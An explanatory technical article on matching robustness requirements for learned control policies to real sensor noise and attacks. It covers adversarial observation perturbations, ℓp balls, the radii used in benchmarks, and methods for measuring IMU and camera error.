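# Matching robustness requirements for learned policies to real sensor noise and attacks

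## Policies, false observations and the perturbation set

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that turns sensor readings into actions. Learned policies balance robots, time traffic lights and steer vehicles. Their sensor readings differ at least slightly from the true values. A robustness requirement states how wrong the readings can be before the policy is allowed to fail, so whoever writes one has to decide which errors it covers.

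Consider a policy that uses a position reading to keep a car in its lane. A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and a mid-size car about 1.85 m, which leaves just under 0.9 m on each side when the car is centred. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) puts the sideways error that such a car can tolerate at 0.85 m on freeways and 0.48 m on local roads. If the car is centred but the reading places it 1 m too far left, the policy steers 1 m to the right, and the right-hand side of the car crosses the line by about 12 cm. If the error persists, the reading then shows the car as centred, and the policy keeps it there. The policy has responded correctly to a false reading. Real position errors can be much larger than a metre. According to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*, a smartphone under open sky is typically accurate to within a radius of 4.9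 m, which is more than the width of a lane, and is less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. Better receivers with correction services are accurate to within a few centimetres.

In the example, the true state, s, is the car's actual position, speed, heading and anything else that affects what happens next. The observation is what the sensors report. A disturbance is any difference between the observation and the true state, whether noise, a fault or an attack causes it. The policy, π, assigns a probability to each action, a, given an observation.

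The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of all rewards along a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100. The value of a state is the expected return when starting from it.

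### The state-adversarial decision process

In an ordinary MDP, the policy acts on the state s itself. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) put an adversary between the state and the policy, and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary, a function ν, replaces s with a false observation ν(s) from the perturbation set B(s), which contains every false observation the model allows when the true state is s. The policy receives ν(s) and draws an action from π(a | ν(s)). The environment then returns the reward and moves on from s, not from ν(s), so the car in the example moves right from its true position.

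Some limit of this kind is necessary, because an adversary free to report anything could make the sensors useless. Zhang and colleagues use the adversary to represent the worst case of measurement noise or of uncertainty in a state estimate, as well as an attacker.

For a fixed policy, the worst that any such adversary can do obeys a Bellman equation, that is, an equation that expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

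Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ by action a. Ṽ(s′) is the value of the next state under the worst adversary (the tilde distinguishes it from the ordinary value), and γ discounts it by one step. The sum over s′ weights each possible next state by its probability p(s′ | s, a), and the sum over a weights each action by its probability under the policy π. The minimum then selects the false observation ŝ that gives the policy the lowest value. The equation differs from the ordinary one because π depends on the false observation ŝ while p depends on the true state s.

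Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by iteration, starting with zero for every state and repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side everywhere until the values stop changing. Suppose the car is centred, with a wall along its right side, and B(s) holds three readings: the correct one, one half a metre too far left and one half a metre too far right. The policy steers to cancel whatever offset the reading shows. Each step gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the current estimates are 10 for the centred car, 9 for a car half a metre to the left and 4 for a car half a metre to the right, beside the wall. The correct reading then gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The reading "too far right" sends the car left and gives 9.1, while the reading "too far left" sends it towards the wall and gives 4.6. The minimum is 4.6, which becomes the centred car's estimate for the next sweep. Both false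 readings are wrong by half a metre, but the adversary chooses the one that sends the car towards the wall because Ṽ is lower there.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the repetition always converges, because each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. They also showed that the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the false observations, its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and a heavy penalty keeps the false observations inside B(s). The proof assumes that the policy acts only on the current observation, and it does not extend to finding a best policy, which may not exist in this setting.

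Exact sweeps are only possible when there are few enough states to check each one. A walking robot's joint angles vary continuously, so testers have to search for a damaging adversary instead, and if they miss the worst one, the policy looks more robust than it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a second neural network as the adversary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a conventionally trained policy earned a return of about 5,690 when its observations were not perturbed. The strongest attack from the 2020 paper cut this to about 270. The trained adversary, limited to the same perturbation set, cut it to about −870 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

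If one perturbation set contains another, the minimum return over the larger set can only be equal or lower. A worst-case return therefore depends on both the policy and B(s), and readers learn very little from it if B(s) isn't given.

### Norms and balls

Most authors describe B(s) by a norm, which measures the size of a disturbance, and a radius ε, the largest size allowed. B(s) then contains every observation within ε of the true state s. Mathematicians call this set a ball, whatever its shape. *TCRL* (2026), a paper on training policies under safety constraints, gives the general form as all ŝ for which the ℓp norm of ŝ − s is at most ε, where p selects the norm.

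Most of what follows uses p = ∞ or p = 2. Suppose a car's sensor for sideways position is wrong by 0.3 m and its sensor for the distance to the vehicle ahead is wrong by 0.4 m. The ℓ∞ norm of this disturbance is the largest single error, 0.4. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the disturbance is inside the ℓ∞ ball but outside the ℓ2 ball.

With two sensors, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a square with sides of 2ε, and the ℓ2 ball of the same radius is the circle that just fits inside it. Only the ℓ∞ adversary can use the corners of the square, where both sensors err by the full ε at once. These corners get farther from the true state as sensors are added. With 100 readings, they are at a straight-line distance of 10ε, while the ℓ2 ball still extends only ε.

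Both balls treat every coordinate alike, and that makes sense only if an error of a given size is equally plausible in each. Here it helped that both sensors report metres. Had the second reported a heading in degrees, a single ε would have compared half a metre with half a degree. Reid and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their work on vehicle positioning by drawing a box with unequal sides around the car. For a mid-size car on a freeway the box allows 0.85 m sideways and 1.50 m lengthways. (Those are limits on what the car can tolerate. A perturbation set should describe the errors that occur, which may be smaller or, as with the smartphone, a good deal larger.)

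### Random noise and changed dynamics

Two older models look similar to the state-adversarial one, and requirements sometimes run them together with it.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the policy also receives something other than the true state, but a fixed probability p(o | s) governs which observation o appears in state s. This noise does not depend on the policy. In the example with the wall, if the three readings were equally likely, the centred car would get 7.9 in that sweep, the average of 10, 9.1 and 4.6, compared with 4.6 under the adversary. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that once the adversary's rule is fixed, finding the best policy against it is a POMDP. They describe the state-adversarial problem as a kind of robust POMDP, in which the policy has to cope with a set of observation processes.

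Random noise can do far less damage than a worst-case disturbance from the same perturbation set. On the Ant robot, uniform random noise cut the policy's return from 5,690 to about 5,260, a loss of under a tenth, while the trained adversary made it negative. A tester who sampled only random noise would have passed this policy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random draws. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it at once. The search does not show how often the failure would occur by chance. A worst case that needs forty sensors to err together, step after step, may never arise by accident, and whether it matters then depends on whether somebody could cause it.

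The other neighbouring model disturbs the dynamics instead of the observations. In a robust MDP, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the transition probabilities p are not known exactly and may lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. The policy receives the true state, and the worst case is taken over the ways the environment can respond. This model suits a car whose tyres have less grip than the designers assumed, or a robot arm that carries an unexpected load. A wet road makes the correct steering command work badly, whereas a false position reading makes the policy issue the wrong command even when the road behaves as expected.

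Some research also lets an opponent push the robot directly, which changes the true state. "Robust reinforcement learning" is a common name for all of this work, so a policy described as "robustly" trained may not have been trained on false observations. Evidence that a policy tolerates changes in friction or mass does not show that it meets a requirement about sensors.

### The parts of a threat model

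A threat model is a statement of what causes disturbances and what they can do. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For sensors, it helps to split capabilities into the channel, size and timing of a disturbance, and to add its source, because many sensor errors involve no attacker. The table lists these parts for the car under ordinary GPS error and under spoofing, in which someone feeds a sensor a false physical signal so that it gives a false reading.

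| Part | Ordinary GPS error | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Signals reflected or blocked by buildings | A person with a radio transmitter |
| Channel | The position reading | The position reading, and anything computed from it |
| Size | Metres in a street, less under open sky | As much as the receiver will accept |
| Timing | For as long as the car is near the buildings | From when the attacker chooses, while in range |
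| Knowledge of the policy | None | Anything from none to a full copy |
| Goal | None | For example, to move the car out of its lane |

Several of these models can apply to a single controller. *MDRC* (2026), a paper on traffic signals, lists corrupted sensors, disrupted communication and partial sensor failure as ways that false observations reach the policy, and it tests random noise and data loss as well as deliberate attacks. A small ball around the true observation describes data loss poorly, because the value the policy receives when a reading is lost may be far from the true one.

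In practice, threat models differ most in how much they assume the adversary knows. In a white-box attack the adversary knows the policy in full, while in a black-box attack it knows almost nothing, except perhaps how the policy responds to queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, on the old security principle that a design will not stay secret. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) objects that research tends to treat knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent, when real attackers fall somewhere in between. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes one such attacker, which has no access to the policy's internals and prepares its attack from recordings of safe runs. Full knowledge is usually the right assumption for a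 requirement, because a policy that withstands a fully informed adversary also withstands a less informed one, provided that both can produce the same false observations.

These differences also limit which results can be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates when the attackers differ in access, knowledge, persistence, physical proximity or goals.

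The state-adversarial formulation assumes an adversary that can act at every step, knows the policy and the environment completely, and aims for the lowest return, which is not always the same as a crash. Its choice at one step does not restrict its choice at the next, so a position reading can jump from one edge of B(s) to the other and back, which a slowly drifting sensor would not do. The formulation does not specify the source of the disturbance, and the designer can express knowledge of its channel and size only through B(s).

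### From measured error to a convenient ball

Zhang and colleagues introduced B(s) as usually a set of "task-specific" neighbouring states and gave "bounded sensor measurement errors" as their example, which implies measuring the sensor before defining the set. Their experiments on simulated robots simply set B(s) to an ℓ∞ ball in normalised units (sensor values rescaled by their mean and standard deviation), with a radius that differs from one robot to the next. These robots have no physical sensors against which anyone could check the radius. The 2021 follow-up paper set its radii similarly.

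This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, since every method faces the same ball. It becomes a problem when later work adopts the ball along with the description. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) calls the ℓ∞ ball "the standard model for small bounded sensor errors" and cites Zhang and colleagues. In the 2026 paper, each observation is a grid whose cells hold 0 or 1, for instance to show whether an obstacle is there. An ℓ∞ ball of any radius below 1 around such a grid contains no other grid of zeros and ones. Every disturbance in the ball therefore produces fractional values, which a working occupancy sensor would not report. The error such a sensor does make, reporting an obstacle where there is none, has size 1 and falls outside the ball.

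Recent papers still use ℓp limits. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its limit from earlier attack papers and presents it as a model of sensor errors or uncertain state estimates. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (November 2026) bounds the adversary by an ℓ∞ distance. The units of these limits also vary between papers. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* applies its limit to raw sensor values, before any rescaling, so the same ε can mean quite different physical errors there and in the work of Zhang and colleagues.

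The best defence of the ℓp ball comes from Carlini and colleagues, who call such threat models "highly limited" but still think them useful. Robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic threats, but a system that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against those threats too. They had mostly image classifiers in mind, and an attacker who can alter an image file can alter every pixel. An attacker on a car may be able to affect only some of its sensors. A spoofer, for example, may be able to move the GPS position by many metres while leaving the wheel-speed sensor untouched. A ball wide enough to cover that GPS error also allows large wheel-speed errors that the spoofer cannot cause, and a policy may fail on those alone. Shrinking the ball to suit the wheel-speed sensor would exclude the spoofing. Neither a pass nor a failure inside the ball therefore settles whether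 the car's policy would withstand the spoofer.

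## What the radii in standard tests mean

Papers on simulated robots often report a policy's return "at ε = 0.075" or "at ε = 0.05" without a unit. These values are fractions of a standard deviation, so converting one to a physical error requires the standard deviation of each sensor reading, which may exist only in the trained policy's saved files.

### Where the numbers come from

Both figures appear in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who tested policies trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DDPG, on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The last two columns of the table give the radii in degrees, assuming the same standard deviations (σ) for every robot.

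| Simulated robot | Readings | Radius ε | Joint angle error if σ = 0.2 rad | Joint velocity error if σ = 2 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 0.05 | 0.6° | 6° per second |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 0.075 | 0.9° | 9° per second |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 0.9° | 9° per second |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 0.2 | 2.3° | 23° per second |
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | 4 | 0.3 | 3.4° | 34° per second |
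| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 11 | 1.5 | 17° | 172° per second |

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why they chose these radii, including why Ant's is four times Walker2d's and Reacher's is thirty times Walker2d's, though their appendices list learning rates, network sizes and training schedules in detail. Their use of the ℓ∞ norm follows earlier papers on attacks.

They may have chosen radii large enough for attacks to do visible damage. On the pendulum at ε = 0.3, four of their five attacks left a conventionally trained policy's score at 1,000, and the fifth cut it to 92. A much smaller radius might have shown no difference between training methods. Choosing a radius this way would be sensible for comparing methods, but it would not be based on any real sensor. One table in the appendix gives Hopper's radius as 0.05, presumably a misprint, since the attack scores next to it are identical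 to those in the main text at 0.075.

For Atari video games, Zhang and colleagues scaled the pixel values from 0 to 1 and set ε to 1/255. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so the adversary can move each pixel by one level, the smallest change the format can store. This was enough to turn a perfect score at Pong into the worst possible one. The frames come from the game program rather than a camera, so the radius does not correspond to any sensor error.

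Later papers kept the same radii for the simulated robots. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) aims to find the strongest attack within whatever radius the tester chooses, which is reasonable for an attack algorithm but does not settle which radius to use. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and justifies these values as "commonly used in prior work". The radii stayed the same even though this paper used version 5 of the simulated robots and the older code depends on version 2.

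Andam and colleagues found that newer methods were also built on code from older ones, and that most successors to the 2020 code inherited a mistake in how it searched the perturbation set. They also found that the code for one method, WocaR-RL, used a radius of 0.01 for every robot when computing which actions an adversary could force during training. If a policy trained this way is tested at 0.075, the test radius is 7.5 times the training radius. Interpreting a robustness result therefore requires knowing both radii.

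### From normalised units to physical errors

Normalising a reading x with mean m and standard deviation σ gives z = (x − m)/σ. An error of d in x changes z by d/σ, because the mean cancels. A limit of ε on the error in z is therefore a limit of ε × σ on the error in x.

This example assumes, for easy arithmetic, that one of Hopper's joint angles has a standard deviation of 0.2 rad while it hops and that the joint's velocity has a standard deviation of 2 rad/s. At ε = 0.075, the adversary can then misreport the angle by up to 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.015 rad, or 0.86°, and the velocity by up to 0.075 × 2 = 0.15 rad/s, or 8.6° per second.

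In physical units, then, the ball is a box with a different side length for each reading. Each length depends on how much that quantity varies while the robot moves, not on the sensor's accuracy, unlike the side lengths of the box that Reid and colleagues drew around their car.

Suppose a robot has identical angle sensors at the hip and the knee, and the joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.1 rad at the hip and 0.5 rad at the knee. At ε = 0.075, the test allows an error of 0.4° at the hip and 2.1° at the knee. If both sensors are accurate to 1°, the test is too lenient at the hip and too harsh at the knee. Changing ε cannot correct both, because it scales both allowed errors by the same factor.

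The test allows almost no error in a reading that hardly varies. If the robot holds its body height steady, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the same radius allows an error of 0.75 mm. A height estimate could easily be wrong by more than that, and the more steadily the policy holds the robot's height, the smaller the error the test allows.

Reacher's radius of 1.5 has the opposite problem. A reading spread evenly over its range has a standard deviation of about 29% of the range's width. If the true value lies in the middle, an adversary who can shift the reading by up to 1.5 standard deviations either way can set it anywhere in the central 87% of the range. Such a reading gives the policy very little information. If the adversary can do this to all eleven readings, a good return shows mainly that the task can be done with poor information.

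### Whose standard deviation?

The conversion assumes that everyone uses the same σ. Zhang and colleagues normalised their robust DDPG policies with standard deviations from data collected with the conventionally trained policy, without an adversary, so a given ε means the same physical error for the robust and conventional policies.

The software library that Andam and colleagues published in 2026 instead saves each trained policy with the running mean and variance of the observations from its training. Two policies for the same robot can therefore have different standard deviations. If a tester normalises the observations with those saved figures and then applies the same ε to both policies, they face different physical errors.

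For example, suppose one policy makes Hopper take long leaps and another makes it take short, steady ones. Assume that the knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.3 rad under the first policy and 0.15 rad under the second. At ε = 0.075, the adversary can misreport the knee angle by 1.3° under the first policy but only 0.6° under the second. The second policy may then score better under attack partly because the adversary can change its knee reading only half as much. This could favour some robust training methods if they tend to produce steadier movement.

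Running standard deviations also depend on the training history. A policy that fell often early in training will have collected readings from many unusual postures. Those readings can raise its standard deviations, and therefore the size of the errors it faces in the test, even if it now walks well.

How much this matters depends on how differently the policies move, which anyone with the saved files can check by comparing the standard deviations. To correct for it, a tester can apply one fixed set of standard deviations to all the policies being compared, or state the limits in raw sensor units, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* does.

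### What else the ball assumes

Even with every side of the box in degrees or metres, an ℓ∞ ball still makes assumptions about how errors combine.

The corners of the box of allowed errors, where every reading is wrong by the full amount, are farther from the true readings for robots with more readings. Hopper and Humanoid share a radius of 0.075, but the straight-line distance to a corner is about 0.25 for Hopper, which has 11 readings, and 1.45 for Humanoid, which has 376. On a physical robot, an error in all the readings at once would need a common cause, such as a faulty power supply, or an attacker with access to the whole observation.

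The ball also allows any combination of errors within it, although real readings are often related. Simulators commonly report an angle as its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. If the adversary adds 0.1 to both, the new pair usually matches no angle. A working sensor that measures the angle and computes its sine and cosine could not produce such a pair, however wrong its measurement was.

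A joint's reported velocity should match the change in its position over time. In the Hopper example, the adversary can make the angle reading 0.015 rad too high at one step and 0.015 rad too low at the next. If the policy acts every 0.01 s, this adds a false change of 0.03 rad in 0.01 s, or 3 rad/s. That is twenty times the largest velocity error in the ball, 0.15 rad/s. A simple program could detect the mismatch by comparing successive angles with the reported velocity, but the policy in the standard test cannot, because it acts only on the current observation.

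For some robots, the ball also leaves out the velocity error that a jump in the angle error would cause. Many controllers have no separate velocity sensor and calculate velocity from successive angles. If the angle error did jump by 0.03 rad in one step, the calculated velocity would be wrong by 3 rad/s, or 1.5 of the assumed standard deviations, which is twenty times the ball's radius. The ball does include the same jump with a nearly correct velocity, which cannot happen on such a robot. A constant angle error would leave the calculated velocity correct.

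Finally, the adversary chooses a new perturbation at each step. Sun and colleagues call ε its budget, which is slightly misleading because using it at one step doesn't reduce what is available at the next. They also show that an attack that uses this freedom to plan ahead, leading the policy step by step into bad states, can do more harm than one that spoils each action separately.

This makes the ball more demanding than a sensor with the same maximum error. The ball includes any constant offset, slow drift or random noise that stays within its bounds, so a good worst-case return also applies to those errors. However, a sequence of errors that no sensor would produce may be the reason for a bad worst-case return.

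### Two benchmarks from 2026

Newer test suites do not always replace the old radii with measured ones. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library for testing policies against combinations of attacks and defences. The library was tested on LunarLander, in which the policy lands a small spacecraft using 8 readings, and on a highway driving task with 25 readings of vehicles' positions and movements. Both tasks use radii of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, which the paper does not connect to any sensor.

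This library applies the attack first in the chain, to the observation that the environment produces, so the meaning of 0.05 depends on how each environment scales its readings. It is an error of 5 m for a distance scaled so that 1 stands for 100 m, and 2.9° for an angle in radians. Two of LunarLander's eight readings are either 0 or 1 and show only whether a leg is touching the ground. As with the obstacle grids described earlier, the ball excludes the error such a sensor makes, which here is a false contact.

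Mohan and colleagues also vary the norm by policy type, using ℓ∞ for policies that choose from a list of actions and ℓ2 for policies that output continuous commands. On the highway task at ε = 0.05, the ℓ∞ adversary can change each of the 25 readings by up to 0.05, which allows a straight-line distance of up to 0.25. The ℓ2 adversary is limited to a straight-line distance of 0.05, or 0.01 per reading if it spreads the error evenly. The two kinds of policy therefore face very different tests at the same ε, so comparing their results is weak evidence of which is more robust.

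One of the library's attacks comes closer to a real restriction on access, since it alters only two readings in each round of its calculation. However, it picks the two that most affect the policy, while a real attacker is limited to the sensors they can access.

The second benchmark, *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that learn a model of how their environment behaves and plan with it. The agents perform simulated tasks, such as pressing a button with a robot arm or balancing a pole, and see them as camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. The adversary has full knowledge of the agent and can alter every pixel within an ℓ∞ limit. The radii run up to 0.12 in the tests of attack timing and 0.16 in the tests of whether an attack on one agent also works on another.

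If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.12 is about 31 brightness levels, compared with one level in the Atari tests of 2020. The stated aim is for the disturbance to remain "visually imperceptible". That is a condition on what a human observer would notice, and it matters when an attacker needs to avoid being seen. It has no bearing on how wrong a camera can be. On a robot whose camera images nobody watches, it may not restrict the attacker either. (Sun and colleagues also describe their adversary as adding imperceptible noise, and they include robots whose observations are lists of numbers. It is hard to say what an imperceptible change in a joint velocity would be.)

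The paper names occlusion, communication faults and sensor interference among the causes of corrupted frames in industrial systems. A hand in front of the lens would change many pixels by much more than 0.12, so the benchmark's perturbation set does not include that change.

ARB4WM does better on timing. Besides attacking every frame, it attacks only the first half of a run, only the second half, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. Zhang, Tan and colleagues include these schedules because an attacker may lack the resources to disturb every frame. At the same radius, attacks on every fourth frame did little more harm than random noise, while attacks on every second frame remained damaging. Attacking the first half of a run was generally worse than attacking the second half, probably because the agent carries early errors forward in its memory. These schedules still allow a completely new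 disturbance in each attacked frame, so they do not represent a dirty lens or a slowly shifting camera. They do show that a requirement specifying only a radius omits timing, which can greatly change how much harm an attack does.

### What a shared radius is good for

Standard radii are worth keeping because they make studies easier to compare. Mohan and colleagues point out that studies of attacks on learned policies differ in their attack settings, radii, measures and ways of reporting, so their claims are hard to reproduce or compare. A fixed radius removes one of those differences and stops researchers from picking the radius at which their own method looks best. Andam and colleagues, for instance, compared six training methods using the same network, number of training steps and radius for each robot. It may not matter much for such comparisons that no sensor has an error of exactly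 0.075 standard deviations.

This works as long as the ranking of the methods doesn't depend on the radius, and often it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found that their robust PPO policies beat the conventional ones under the strongest attack at every ε they tested. Andam and colleagues tried three radii on each of three robots against one type of attack, and their own method came first each time. But the two older methods in that comparison swapped ranks on Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues' method had the higher worst-case return at ε = 0.05 (about 800 against 540), while Radial had the higher one at 0.075 (about 540 against 410). The returns at 0.05 varied so widely that the swap may be due to chance, but it is still a reason to test at more than one radius before preferring one method.

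Both 2026 benchmarks test several radii and average the results into one score, which is convenient for ranking. Separate results would be more useful to someone with a particular sensor, who could read off the return at the radius nearest to that sensor's error. The average includes results at radii that may be far too small or far too large for the sensor.

For a decision about a particular machine, the return matters more than the ranking, and it can change quickly with ε. On Walker2d, the worst-case return of the best method in the comparison by Andam and colleagues fell from about 3,190 at ε = 0.05 to about 910 at ε = 0.1. With the standard deviation of 0.2 rad assumed earlier, those radii correspond to joint-angle errors of 0.6° and 1.1°. Whether the policy is acceptable could therefore depend on half a degree of sensor error, and an engineer cannot tell from a radius used in earlier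 papers whether the real error is closer to 0.6° or 1.1°.

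## Measuring ordinary sensor error

To tell whether a joint sensor is off by 0.6° or 1.1°, an engineer has to record its readings while knowing the true angle. An engineer can know a sensor's true value by holding it fixed, for example by leaving a gyroscope on a bench, where it should measure almost no rotation. Another way is to measure the same quantity at the same time with a much more accurate instrument. The whole recording is worth keeping because two sensors with the same typical error can affect a policy very differently.

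### Kinds of error

| Error | In a log | Effect on a controller |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Readings scatter around the true value, each independent of the last | Jittery commands, though much of the error averages out over many steps |
| Bias | The whole trace sits a constant distance from the true value | A steady offset, such as a car that drives 20 cm left of centre |
| Drift | The offset wanders over minutes or hours | A policy that works at the start of a run and fails later |
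| Quantisation | The trace moves in equal steps | Small movements disappear, and velocities calculated from the readings jump |
| Saturation | The trace flattens or turns erratic near the sensor's limit | Large errors during the most violent movements |
| Outliers | Single values far from their neighbours | A sudden wrong command |
| Dropout | Gaps, repeated old values or a default such as zero | Commands based on an old or meaningless value |
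| Delay | The right shape, but late | An error that grows with speed, and corrections that come too late |

A sensor error that is trivial in one reading can become serious in another calculated from it. Suppose an angle sensor divides a full turn into 4,096 steps of 0.088°. The rounding error is then at most 0.044°, about a twentieth of what the standard Hopper test allowed in the earlier example. But if the controller calculates velocity from angles measured 0.01 s apart, a one-step difference changes the velocity by 8.8° per second, slightly more than the largest velocity error in the same test.

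Delay is easy to miss because a late reading was correct when the sensor took it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous racing drone that reached 28 m/s. At that speed, a position that is 17 ms old is wrong by almost half a metre. In a simulation of this delay on a race track, treating each late image as current gave a typical position error of 0.289 m. Using the images' time stamps to correct for the delay cut the error to 0.103 m.

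The standard deviation of the readings also does not show how much harm an error will do. Grimaldi, Di Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism*, simulated a stationary underwater vehicle for three hours with two models of its speed sensor. The readings scattered by about 0.02 m/s in both, but the second model also had a small bias that varied over time. When they integrated the speeds to estimate the vehicle's position, the position error grew by 0.21 m per hour with the first model and 0.56 m per hour with the second. They consider the larger drift more realistic, though they did not compare either model with a real speed sensor.

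### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, combines gyroscopes, which measure the rate of rotation, with accelerometers. The standard test for both is the Allan variance. The tester records the sensor at rest for hours, cuts the recording into blocks of length τ, averages each block and compares neighbouring averages:

σ_A²(τ) = ½ ⟨(ḡₖ₊₁ − ḡₖ)²⟩

Here ḡₖ is the average of block k, and the angle brackets denote the average over all neighbouring pairs. If the blocks differ only by independent noise, the squared difference is on average twice the variance of a single block's average, so the formula halves it. The tester repeats this for many block lengths τ and plots the square root, called the Allan deviation, against τ on logarithmic axes.

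White noise gives σ_A = σ_w/√τ, a line that falls with slope −½ because longer averages remove more noise. A bias that takes a small random step at every moment gives σ_A = σ_b√(τ/3), which rises with slope +½ because the bias moves further over longer blocks. Most curves therefore fall, flatten and then rise. The falling line equals σ_w at τ = 1 s, and the rising line equals σ_b at τ = 3 s. *Overcoming the Intrinsic Performance Limitations of MEMS IMU via Diffusion-Based Generative Learning* (2026) also fits quantisation noise to the same curve.

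Schubert, Goll and colleagues (2018), in *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry*, left a Bosch BMI160, a small and cheap IMU, at rest for 111 hours. For its gyroscope they found σ_w = 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ rad/s/√Hz and σ_b = 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ rad/s²/√Hz. At 200 readings per second, the first figure means that a single reading scatters by about 0.065° per second. The second looks negligible, but its effect builds up when a robot adds up rotation rates to track its heading. After a time t, white noise has caused a typical heading error of σ_w√t, and the wandering bias one of σ_b√(t³/3). If the bias starts at zero and nothing corrects the heading, the results are:

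| Time | Heading error from white noise | Heading error from wandering bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.014° | 0.002° |
| 1 hour | 0.28° | 16° |

A bench test lasting a few seconds would have measured the white noise but not the error that matters most after an hour. The accelerometer's white noise was 1.4 × 10⁻³ m/s²/√Hz, or about 0.02 m/s² per reading. Both this and the gyroscope's white noise were somewhat lower than the manufacturer's typical values. The example gyroscope in *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022) has roughly 1/550 of the BMI160's white noise.

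The recording has to be much longer than the timescale of the drift being measured. The US Air Force Academy ECE course material *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* gives about six hours as typical. In *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023), a one-hour recording produced a curve that stopped falling at about 250 s. An hour contains only 14 blocks of that length, so the rising part of such a curve is based on very few comparisons.

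A long recording may also show whether the drift has a limit. If something pulls the bias back towards its usual value, the curve eventually turns down again, as the 2022 paper on aircraft explains. If the curve is still rising where the data end, the recording gives no upper limit for the drift.

*Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) notes that Allan variance misses a constant bias, because subtracting neighbouring averages cancels it. For a gyroscope, the average reading at rest gives the bias. An accelerometer at rest also measures gravity, so a table that tilts by 1° adds a false sideways reading of 0.17 m/s², more than eight times the BMI160's noise. Turning the sensor over separates the bias from gravity. An axis reads gravity plus bias when it points straight up and minus gravity plus bias when it points straight down, so the average of the two readings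 is the bias.

The larger gap is that a sensor at rest does not vibrate, heat up next to a motor or reach the end of its range. When Schubert and colleagues used their IMU in motion, they raised the noise figures above the measured values to allow for vibration and other unmodeled effects. Bench results are best treated as a lower limit on sensor error in use.

A simulator can overstate some sensor errors and understate others. Grimaldi and colleagues compared an underwater simulator's IMU with more than nine hours of data from a real one. The simulated gyroscope had too much white noise and almost none of the real device's slow drift. A policy trained in this simulator would learn to cope with jitter but not with drift. The team's replacement model adds the drift, along with correlated noise, rounding, range limits, temperature effects and vibration.

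### Cameras

Light reaches a pixel as separate photons, whose number varies by chance even when the scene does not change. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count has a variance of N (a Poisson distribution). The electronics add roughly Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ_r². A camera that outputs g brightness levels per electron has an average output of ȳ = gN, and the variance of its output is

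Var(y) = g²N + σ_r² = gȳ + σ_r²

The noise therefore depends on the signal. Suppose a pixel holds 10,000 electrons at full brightness, which the camera reports as level 255. The random variation is √10,000 = 100 electrons, or about 2.5 levels. At one hundredth of that brightness, it falls to 10 electrons, or about 0.25 levels, but rises from 1% of the signal to 10%. The Atari tests described earlier let the adversary change every pixel by one level, which would be too little to cover the noise in this camera's bright pixels and more than enough for its dark ones.

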